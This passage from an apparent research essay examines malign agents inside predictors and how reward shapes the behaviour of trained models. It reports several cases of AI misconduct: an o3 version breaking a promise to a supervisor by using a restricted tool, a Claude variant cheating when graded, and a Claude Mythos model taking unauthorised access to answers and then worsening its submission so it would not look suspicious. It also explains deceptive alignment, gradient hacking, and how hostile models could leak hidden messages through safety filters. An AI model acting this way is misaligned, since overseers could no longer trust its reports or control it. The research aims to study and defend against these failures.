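Demski thought it settled the matter if a malign agent controlled any output, because a sufficiently intelligent one would find a way to exploit it. Cohen accepted this as a reason to keep looking for better methods but not as a prediction of what would happen. A world that could survive a malign agent with a 20-bit message might not survive one with unlimited messages, and treating all leaks alike ignores that difference. Cohen's point is good, even if M sometimes has 45 chances to err. M can mainly influence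 who decides and when, whereas in an ordinary mixture it could influence what the system did.

### How long a person has to be available

Demski's remaining objection was that developers can't know when the imitator has finished learning, so they can't rely on keeping it in a safe place until then to avoid badly timed requests for help. A short program can copy the demonstrator for a very long time before doing something else, and no computable function of the program's length gives an upper limit on that time. The imitator can't tell such a program from the true model until their behavior differs, so it may need to ask for help at any time in the future.

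This is compatible with the theorem, which limits how much the imitator asks in total but not when it last asks. Cohen thought that keeping a person available was a small burden. One person could serve many copies of the imitator, although advance warnings would sometimes call her when she wasn't needed.

### From imitators to generative models

Cohen and Hutter returned to the imitator in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, written with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper concerns a common way to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which developers start from a model that imitates people and penalise the agent for straying too far from it. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much the imitator's expected log loss exceeds the agent's when both predict the agent's actions.

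If the imitator is an ordinary mixture, a malign hypothesis M can matter even if it has very little weight. Suppose M has 1/22,000 of the weight. An agent that copies M exactly then diverges from the mixture by at most ln 22,000, or about 10 nats, over its whole lifetime. If M's plan earns a high reward, an agent allowed to diverge by 10 nats can adopt it completely. The same problem can arise without a malign hypothesis, because a mixture also has to give some weight to simple behaviour that its data haven't ruled out in new situations.

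An experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows a harmless version of this. A language model played a teacher who received reward when a student's replies sounded positive. It was allowed to diverge from the original model by 20 nats, and it used much of that allowance early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and each silent reply counted as neutral, which reliably gave the teacher half the maximum reward. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching 89 per cent of the time.

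The consensus rule prevents this in theory. As long as the true model is in the leading group, the imitator's unaided probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so an agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of her. The agent therefore can't do anything she would never do. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large model. Cohen and his co-authors think an ensemble of networks may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the main hypotheses consistent with the data.

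Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from an ensemble and assume that at least s of its k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with probability

average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it ÷ average of all k

The algorithm produces nothing after R rejections. For any definition of "unsafe", its chance of an unsafe output is provably at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s = 1 and a single attempt, each output has the same probability as under the minimum rule, so one hostile model can block every output.

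With a larger s, M loses most of that power. Suppose two of the pharmacist's three models are safe, so s is 2. A single attempt then produces an action 51 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent under the minimum rule. Four attempts produce at least one action 94 per cent of the time. The chance of dispensing the drug in four attempts is 2.8 per cent, below the guaranteed limit of 6 per cent. Demski's objection about timing is weaker here, but the algorithm counts models instead of weighting them by their record, so the user has to know in advance how many are safe.

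Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of images, one of which hid an invented credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with the number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never did. It returned no picture for 37 per cent of the prompts when allowed one attempt, but always returned one when allowed four. This was an easy test, because the hostile source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture zero.

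The algorithm almost always produces nothing when asked for a long text, because two safe language models can phrase the same answer in so many ways that they seldom give any one text a similar probability. It works better with short answers from a fixed list. Each accepted answer can also leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits chosen by a hostile model. With R = 4 attempts, that is 2.3 bits, so nine answers could in principle carry Cohen's 20-bit message, and the algorithm doesn't remove the model that sent it. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a version that tracks failed attempts and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task.

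## Learners that can change their own data: two experiments

The bank run and the diagnostic log were calculations of what a learner could gain by influencing its own data. Two sets of experiments gave real learning programs that opportunity. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a learner to exploit it. Rubi Hudson, who proposed making predictors compete for a fixed total score, later tested whether that competition removes the incentive to do so.

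Krueger and colleagues had in mind a news site that judges its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by changing the audience so that clicks become easier to predict. They call this second kind of incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They suspected that a small change in the training method could reveal it.

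### A game against one's own past

In the simplest test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against itself. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating is a failure because the learner gives up reward now and improves its own later situation.

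In a companion test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. The best forecast for the current round is zero for both. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting just over 0.5 then adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected loss and removes 1 from the next round's. A learner that does this every round lowers its average loss from 2 to about 1.25.

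With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. They defected in the game and didn't make the false forecast.

### Adding selection

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and each learner's update rule stayed the same, but learners in large populations with frequent selection often failed both tests.

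Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop selected learners after every round, based only on that round's reward. The outer loop's longer time horizon therefore can't be the only explanation for cooperation. It may still contribute when selection happens after, say, ten rounds, because that favours learners that made the later rounds easier.

In an example adapted from theirs, five learners all cooperate, and after each round the outer loop replaces the worst with a copy of the best. One learner switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it. In the next round the original defector earns −0.5, and a round later its copy does too. The three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop begins to replace the defectors, and by the sixth round all five cooperate again. This happens without any planning ahead, because a learner that cooperates now probably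 also cooperated in the last round, and so tends to be in a better situation when the outer loop compares rewards.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward produced cooperation only if the total covered more than one round, as the first explanation predicts. To test the second, they used Q-learning without an outer loop, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. From a specially chosen starting point, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and in longer runs the behaviour lasted for 50,000 rounds. The first defection after a spell of cooperation earns 0.5, so the learner switches to defecting. It then earns −0.5 each time until its estimate for defecting drops and it switches back. Without the special starting point, Q-learning always learned to defect.

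In the earlier shop example, M gained nothing by making the opening hours regular because its rivals were forecasting the same shop. Here each learner has its own environment, so it alone benefits from any improvement it makes there, and selection favors it for that.

Krueger and colleagues propose removing the benefit of cooperating through context swapping, which moves each learner to the next copy of the environment after every round. A lone defector then always arrives where a cooperator has just been and earns 0.5 each round, while any cooperator that follows it earns −1. Selection therefore spreads defection, the intended behaviour. Context swapping brought failures down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated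 up to 20 per cent of the time.

### A recommender that narrows its audience

In a more realistic experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current reader will click, and the site puts that article at the top of the page. Readers of that type then become slightly more interested in that type of article. The more the top article interests readers, the more likely they are to return.

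They ran the simulation 20 times with an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps and 20 times without it, using populations of 20 networks. With selection, the networks became accurate sooner, but the mix of readers and the readers' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

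Faster learning alone might explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks of equal accuracy. Below 60 per cent accuracy, the audience changed less with selection than with ordinary training, but above 60 per cent it changed more. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong predictors can pick up the incentive that selection reveals.

In the simulation, selection for accuracy amplified the recommender's effect on its readers' interests, but only when the audience started out roughly evenly mixed and readers came and went faster than their interests changed. The designers built the effect itself into the simulation, so the results are not evidence of whether real recommenders change their readers.

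Context swapping didn't work here. It slowed learning in the runs without selection and made no significant difference to the audience in the runs with selection. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site become less alike, so a forecast that suits one audience is wrong for another. Context swapping seems to need environments that stay interchangeable, and real audiences are unlikely to stay that way.

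### An adviser that prefers the predictable option

Hudson studies a predictor that advises someone on a decision. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No single forecast can be accurate, as with the regulator who rescued banks. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is exactly 70 per cent, which is just too low to trigger the extra care. Its expected loss is 0.44 nats, compared with at least 1.03 for any forecast high enough to trigger the care. A predictor that maximised accuracy would therefore leave these patients without extra care.

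The doctors could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that accurate forecasts exist again if they are conditional on observed facts that account for all of the forecast's influence on the outcome, as the treatment does here. But accurate forecasts do not always score best. If the predictor honestly reports that 20 per cent of patients die with extra care and 90 per cent die without it, the doctors give the care and the predictor's expected loss is 0.50. If it falsely claims that 95 per cent die even with extra care, the doctors withhold the care. Only the accurate forecast of 90 per cent is then scored, and the expected loss is 0.33.

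M did the same when it understated the merits of plan A, but M wanted plan B for reasons of its own. This adviser needs no motive beyond accuracy, because an outcome with a 90 per cent chance is easier to predict than one with a 20 per cent chance. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can make a single adviser reliably honest.

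### Two advisers and one fixed total

Hudson's solution is to ask two advisers and give each its own score minus the other's. For each option, the doctors use only the more favourable of the two forecasts. In the table, one adviser is honest and the other may lie.

| The other adviser's lie | What the doctors do | Liar's expected loss | Honest adviser's expected loss | Liar's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
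| None | Give extra care | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "95 per cent die with extra care" | Give extra care | 2.41 | 0.50 | −1.91 |
| "5 per cent die without extra care" | Withhold it | 2.70 | 0.33 | −2.38 |

The doctors ignore the pessimistic lie because the honest adviser's forecast is more favourable, and then they score the lie. They act on the optimistic lie, so they score that too. If both advisers exaggerate the danger of extra care in the same way, each scores zero, but either could gain 1.91 by telling the truth.

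Joint scoring can fail if the advisers know different things, as with M's secret message about the power station. It can also fail without a secret message, if one adviser is simply ignorant. If the second adviser always reports 50 per cent, its expected loss is 0.69 whatever the doctors do, so its score no longer cancels what the first adviser gains from a predictable outcome.

The decision-maker also has to describe the options in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose. An adviser can still influence what she orders, for instance by predicting that she won't enjoy the meal, which might lead her to pick something cheap. More detail means more options, but Hudson proves that the decision-maker can find the best one by repeatedly splitting the list in half, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons.

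Joint scoring limits which lies work, but M still has reasons to steer, because it may accept a bad score to get what it wants. With an honest adviser present, M can no longer block a good option by making it sound worse than it is. It has to promise too much for a bad option, and the doctors will then see the result, though a single false promise could still do great harm.

In Hudson's toy problem with eight actions, a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions with the best predicted results. Hudson trained the forecaster with a method that accounted for how its forecasts changed the decision. Without joint scoring, it became the most accurate forecaster on the actions the decision-maker took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.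 Once the forecast for an action was bad, training favoured steering the decision-maker away from that action over correcting the forecast. With joint scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

The experiments by Hudson and by Krueger and colleagues test what the environment and the training method reward. None of them shows an inner agent with separate goals. In the prisoner's dilemma trained by the ordinary method, the whole learner was one number that set the probability of defecting, so it could not represent a plan. In Hudson's experiment, the training pushed the forecaster to influence the decision. The experiments do support one part of the malign-prior argument, that selection for a good score can favour influence over the data even when nobody asked for it.

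### Four routes to a predictor that steers

Most developers don't train predictors on the effects of their forecasts, so why would a predictor learn to steer events? *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four routes:

1. The predictor searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it that way or because training produced such a search.
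2. Some other selection pressure acts on top of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks), such as population-based training or competition between companies.
3. The predictor learns only from historical data, but then seeks accuracy through influence once people use it in a setting where it has some.
4. Developers create powerful models by a method that doesn't rely on gradients at all.

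Krueger and colleagues' work is direct evidence for the second route, at least in toy settings. The third route is the most relevant to language models trained as forecasters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from questions about past events and forecast about as well as a 120-billion-parameter model. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a 14-billion-parameter model learned from prediction-market questions and matched or beat OpenAI's o1. Neither model could change the events in its training data, so the training didn't reward influence. That doesn't settle what such a model would do once people act on its forecasts.

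Training on live events would remove this protection. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) cites FutureWorld, a 2026 training environment that rewards forecasters according to how real events turn out. If people act on the forecasts, this is the arrangement Finnveden warned about. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model trained as a forecaster changed the events that determined its score.

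Experiments on models that learn from users' reactions come closer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises research in which models trained on users' approval learned to exploit those users' vulnerabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by contrast, a language model learned from "Love Reactions", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent in the most strongly optimised version. Affectionate farewells had often earned such reactions before, so the model was exploiting an existing pattern and did not need to change its users.

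The best field evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest to a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended. The recommender had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity videos.

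This confirms that a real recommender's choices determine what it later learns, and that a short disturbance can have lasting effects. But the platform's staff caused the disturbance, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender discovered tastes the users already had. Krueger and colleagues had assumed that exposure creates new interest. *SimUSER* (2025) gives some support for that assumption. Its 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But language models played the users, so this is weak evidence about people.

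To find out whether a predictor already in use affects the outcomes it predicts, someone has to vary its forecasts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops tests of this kind for cases where the outcome may depend on both the person and the prediction. A hospital, for example, could compare similar patients who received different forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke's device, which hides some forecasts at random, would allow a similar comparison. Such a test could show that forecasts change what happens to patients, but not whether the predictor had learned to exploit this effect.

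## A neural network trained by gradient descent

Bayes' rule never changes a hypothesis. When M deviates it loses weight, but it keeps its goal and would make the same forecast again if it got the chance. A neural network, by contrast, learns by changing. Its forecasts depend on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of examples, the training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it:

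new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the step size, and the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. This method is called gradient descent. The program keeps only the latest version of a single network, so it has no list of hypotheses and no weight to assign to an inner agent. Some of the weight accounting still applies, most clearly in a network built to resemble a mixture.

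### A network that resembles a mixture

Suppose C, H and M are fixed parts of a network, and training can adjust only a score for each part. The network converts the scores into shares by dividing e^score for each part by the sum of all three such terms. It then averages the three forecasts using those shares. When an outcome happens, a gradient step changes M's score by

η × (w′(M) − w(M))

where w(M) is M's share and w′(M) is the weight that Bayes' rule would give it next. A part's score therefore rises in exactly the cases where its Bayesian weight would.

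But a single large deviation reduces an inner agent's weight much less under gradient descent than under Bayes' rule. In round 11 of the three-hypothesis example, M's deviation left it with an eightieth of H's weight under Bayes' rule. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would reduce M's share relative to H's by only about 8 per cent. If M had given the outcome a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would have eliminated it, while gradient descent would have reduced its relative share by about 9 per cent.

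In a Bayesian mixture, H and M keep the same ratio for as long as they make the same forecasts. But under gradient descent, a part's score changes in proportion to the share it already has. If M starts with a share of 0.10 and H with 0.05, M's score rises twice as fast as H's although their forecasts are identical, and the gap keeps widening until C has almost disappeared.

| C's remaining share | M's share ÷ H's, Bayes' rule | M's share ÷ H's, gradient descent with small steps |
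|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 2 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 3.2 |
| 10 per cent | 2 | 7.2 |
| 1 per cent | 2 | 21.5 |

H would benefit just as much if it had the head start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a small model to illustrate similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in reinforcement learning, and focuses on how much depends on the model's state before that training begins.

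### Repairing the agent

Real training also changes the parts themselves. Suppose that in situations M recognises as decisive, it subtracts a parameter d from its estimate of the log-odds before reporting a forecast, and that everywhere else it reports its estimate unchanged. If the true probability is 0.8 and d is about 6, M reports 0.01. Each time the learner scores such a forecast, gradient descent lowers d by an average of η × (0.8 − M's forecast), where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, about 120 scored deviations bring the forecast back up to 0.7.

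Gradient descent therefore reduces M's influence more slowly than Bayes' rule does, but unlike Bayes' rule, it can make M honest. This works only if the learner scores forecasts in the decisive situations. If it never does, d has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 6 however long training lasts. The ten questions about nuclear waste would then be as unprotected with a network as with a mixture.

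In practice d probably wouldn't stay exactly the same. Networks reuse the same parameters for many purposes, so training on ordinary questions could accidentally weaken or strengthen the deviation. A correction might make M less inclined to mislead anyone, or it might leave M's goal unchanged and make M better at recognizing which questions get scored.

Such a network may not contain a separate H. In gradient descent, the nearest thing to an honest rival is a version of the same network with slightly different parameters, one that deviates a little less. If both versions make the same forecasts on every training example, the gradient doesn't favour either.

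### Do parts of a network compete?

Demski's example of hypotheses that write to a log concerned a Bayesian predictor, but he thought something similar might happen in neural networks. He relied on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network works mainly like a collection of small subnetworks ("tickets"), each of which is in effect a hypothesis about all the data. In his simplified picture, gradient descent adjusts how much weight the last layer gives each ticket but changes little inside the tickets. One ticket is malign and sometimes passes on bad information to further its plans. Training reduces its weight each time, but it soon regains that weight because it is the best predictor overall. It may also steer events towards situations that the other tickets predict badly.

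A newer version of this picture drops the subnetworks. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has published a "behavioral selection model", in which training selects among cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside an AI that affect its actions. One such pattern might make a robot grab any rubbish near the centre of its view. How a pattern fares depends on whether its effects lead training to reinforce it and on how likely it was to begin with, a split that Redwood compares to Bayesian updating. Instead of weight, the model uses influence, which *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes as the degree to which a pattern is counterfactually responsible for the AI's actions. This is less tidy than a Bayesian weight. If either of two patterns would produce the same action alone, removing one changes nothing, so on a literal reading neither seems to have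 any influence.

The case against this picture starts from the fact that a gradient measures the effect of each parameter on the loss for the current examples. Suppose M makes a worse forecast today in order to gain something next month. Today's loss goes up, so training weakens whatever produced the deviation. When M forecasts very well next month, training strengthens whatever produced those forecasts, but not the earlier decision to deviate. A Bayesian hypothesis has a single weight, so its good forecasts also increase the influence of its plans. Gradient descent can change M's parts separately, keeping its knowledge of the weather and removing its habit of misreporting. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues fit this account, since their learners seldom gave up reward for a later advantage until an outer loop began copying whole learners.

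Gradient descent can also miss side channels altogether. Suppose a network learns to make its output match a measured quantity, but people read something inside the network and react so that the quantity always ends up one unit above the output. Each step raises the output, the quantity rises by the same amount, and the loss never falls. Demski gave a similar example and concluded that a network in this position may keep changing without optimising anything. In a Bayesian mixture, by contrast, a hypothesis that could predict people's reaction would have gained weight by doing so.

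The argument about credit is probably the best reason to expect fewer malign agents in networks than in mixtures. But it applies only to sacrifices that the learner scores, and an agent that is accurate throughout training makes none. It also assumes that training can separate M's forecasting skill from its plan. Gradient descent follows the slope at the network's present position and can't jump to a better network elsewhere. If M's forecasting relies on the same machinery as its planning, every small change that weakens the planning may also make the forecasts worse. Training would then leave M in place even if a better network without any plans existed. An early lead could make this more likely, since a part that already has influence receives larger gradients and the other parts are under less pressure to learn the same skill.

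Demski's concession about training sets that offer nothing to manipulate also applies to networks, but he added that training can teach a network how to keep learning. A network with memory may keep adapting after the developers stop changing its parameters. Its learned way of adapting could then have the faults of a Bayesian mixture even though gradient descent did not.

### Deceptive alignment

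In these pictures the malign agent is one part of the network. Hubinger and colleagues consider the case where the whole network is the agent. They call an optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not on everything it might meet later, as with the maze agent that sought red things. Deceptive alignment is an extreme form of this, in which a capable optimiser behaves as if it shared the training objective although it doesn't. They give three conditions for it:

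1. The optimiser's objective extends across parameter updates, so that it cares about what happens after the present example.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually, because training stops or because of something it does itself.

An optimiser that cared only about its current output would have no reason to protect its later self. One that cared about the future but knew nothing about training would pursue its own objective immediately, and gradient descent would correct it. One that cared about the future and knew about training, but expected training to continue forever, would never see a safe moment to stop cooperating.

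If M deviates on a scored prediction, it loses influence but keeps its goal, whereas a gradient update can change a network's objective. Judged by the network's current objective, that may be worse than losing influence, so a deceptive optimiser has a stronger reason than M to avoid errors during training. Its good record would then be even weaker evidence about its later behaviour, because once training ends, its outputs depend on its own objective rather than the one it was trained for.

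Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that current systems certainly did not produce dangerous optimisers of this kind. Since then, the requirement that a model understand its own training has become much easier to meet. OpenAI reports that by the end of one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how people might be testing or grading it that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. This does not show whether any model has an objective that extends beyond its current task, which is harder to observe.

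A model might also try to influence its own training, since its outputs affect the gradients. Researchers call this gradient hacking. If the model is learning to predict a fixed collection of text, the examples and the right answers stay the same whatever it does. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are the examples, so it has more influence over what it learns.

### How behaviour spreads when training rewards results

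The malign-prior argument is about predictors, but most of the relevant evidence from 2026 comes from models trained to earn reward. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to train it on various tasks. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards.

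*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the result with the replicator equation, the model of natural selection that matches Bayes' rule. A behaviour's share of the attempts changes as follows:

gain in log-weight per batch = κη × the behaviour's average advantage

The constant κη depends on the training recipe. Advantage plays the role here that relative accuracy plays in a Bayesian mixture, where a hypothesis's log-weight changes by its log score minus the mixture's. Suppose a behaviour gains 0.05 nats per batch on its alternatives. If it starts in 1 per cent of attempts, it reaches half of them after about 92 batches. If it starts in 0.01 per cent, it takes about 184 batches, which is only twice as long even though the behaviour was a hundred times rarer.

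The same reasoning implies that average reward grows in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group. When every attempt earns the same reward, learning stops, just as Bayesian weights stop changing when all hypotheses agree. The developers fitted the constant of proportionality on one training run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. This is good evidence that behaviours gain influence by scoring well, in roughly the way hypotheses gain weight. The behaviours were whatever the model happened to do, and none involved deliberate deviation.

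Training can also spread traits that the reward function doesn't measure. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts have some irrelevant trait, and 60 per cent of those attempts succeed, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success, the trait's share would rise to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or 27 per cent. The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the increase as the covariance between trait and success divided by the average success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with a small simulated policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and the experimenters varied how strongly a trait correlated with quality without changing the reward function. Traits became more common when they correlated with high quality and rarer when they correlated with low quality.

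M's plan could persist along with its accuracy in the same way, so an unrewarded goal doesn't have to disappear. However, the trait spreads only while it correlates with high reward, and further training could break that correlation. In the experiment, the trait gained influence through this correlation, again without anything planning it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

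A rough calculation shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose a whole training run can add 20 nats to the log-weight of a strategy that succeeds throughout. With only one environment, reward-seeking and a habit suited to that environment both gain 20 nats, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten environments, a habit that works in just one of them gains 2 nats, while reward-seeking works in all ten and still gains 20. That 18-nat difference is enough to make up for starting out 66 million times rarer. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant however unlikely it is at the start. The toy model and the framework both explain how a strategy gains influence by scoring well, but neither shows a model deviating to serve another goal.

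### Models that side with their grader

Reward-seeking matters here because an inner agent might seek reward for its own reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values the reward itself and one that seeks reward to avoid modification and keep some other objective, as in deceptive alignment.

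A reward-seeking model does not always cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig a program to pass its tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model does what its developers wanted, but for the wrong reason. M is in a similar position during its honest rounds.

To tell such a model from one that wants to do what its developers intend, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader liked a certain style of code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap for a feature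 f as

how often the copy uses f when the grader likes it − how often the other copy uses f when the grader dislikes it

The authority's preference is always the opposite of the grader's, so a model that follows the authority gets a negative gap. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in its instructions because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

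They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and an invented EU law, so the training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

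In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

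The rate of 87 per cent was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents. In three of these four cases, the documents lowered the rate well below its earlier level. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference in rate between the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. When they trained three more versions to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please on a set of short programming tasks.

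These results fit the idea that a strategy gains influence by earning reward, but they don't show the kind of deviation M makes. M gives up some of its score to get something else, while the late version of o3 broke its promise to get what it thought would score well. If the models were seeking reward only to protect another objective, this experiment wouldn't reveal it.

The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain this, but nobody has tested that.

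An experiment at Anthropic suggests that learned misbehaviour can depend closely on whether a grader is present. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed reinforcement learning tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated often on graded tasks. On ordinary requests it was no worse than the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do things it otherwise refused if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. The bad behaviour had gained influence by earning reward, and it was confined to situations the model could recognise. M's deviations also depend on recognising the right moment, but M would wait until nobody was scoring it, unlike this model, which misbehaved when it was being graded.

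Models can pick up bad behaviour without an inner agent or influence earned through accurate prediction. For example, they can absorb from their training text the expectation that AI systems are misaligned.

The nearest thing to a deliberate deviation comes from Anthropic's system card for an early Claude Mythos model, as Højmark and colleagues describe it. The model, which Anthropic had trained partly by reinforcement learning, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately made its solution worse before submitting it, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Withholding a better answer for strategic reasons resembles M giving up a little weight for a later advantage. However, the advantage here was probably just to escape detection on the same task, and nothing suggests that the model had earned anyone's trust through accuracy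 in order to use it later.
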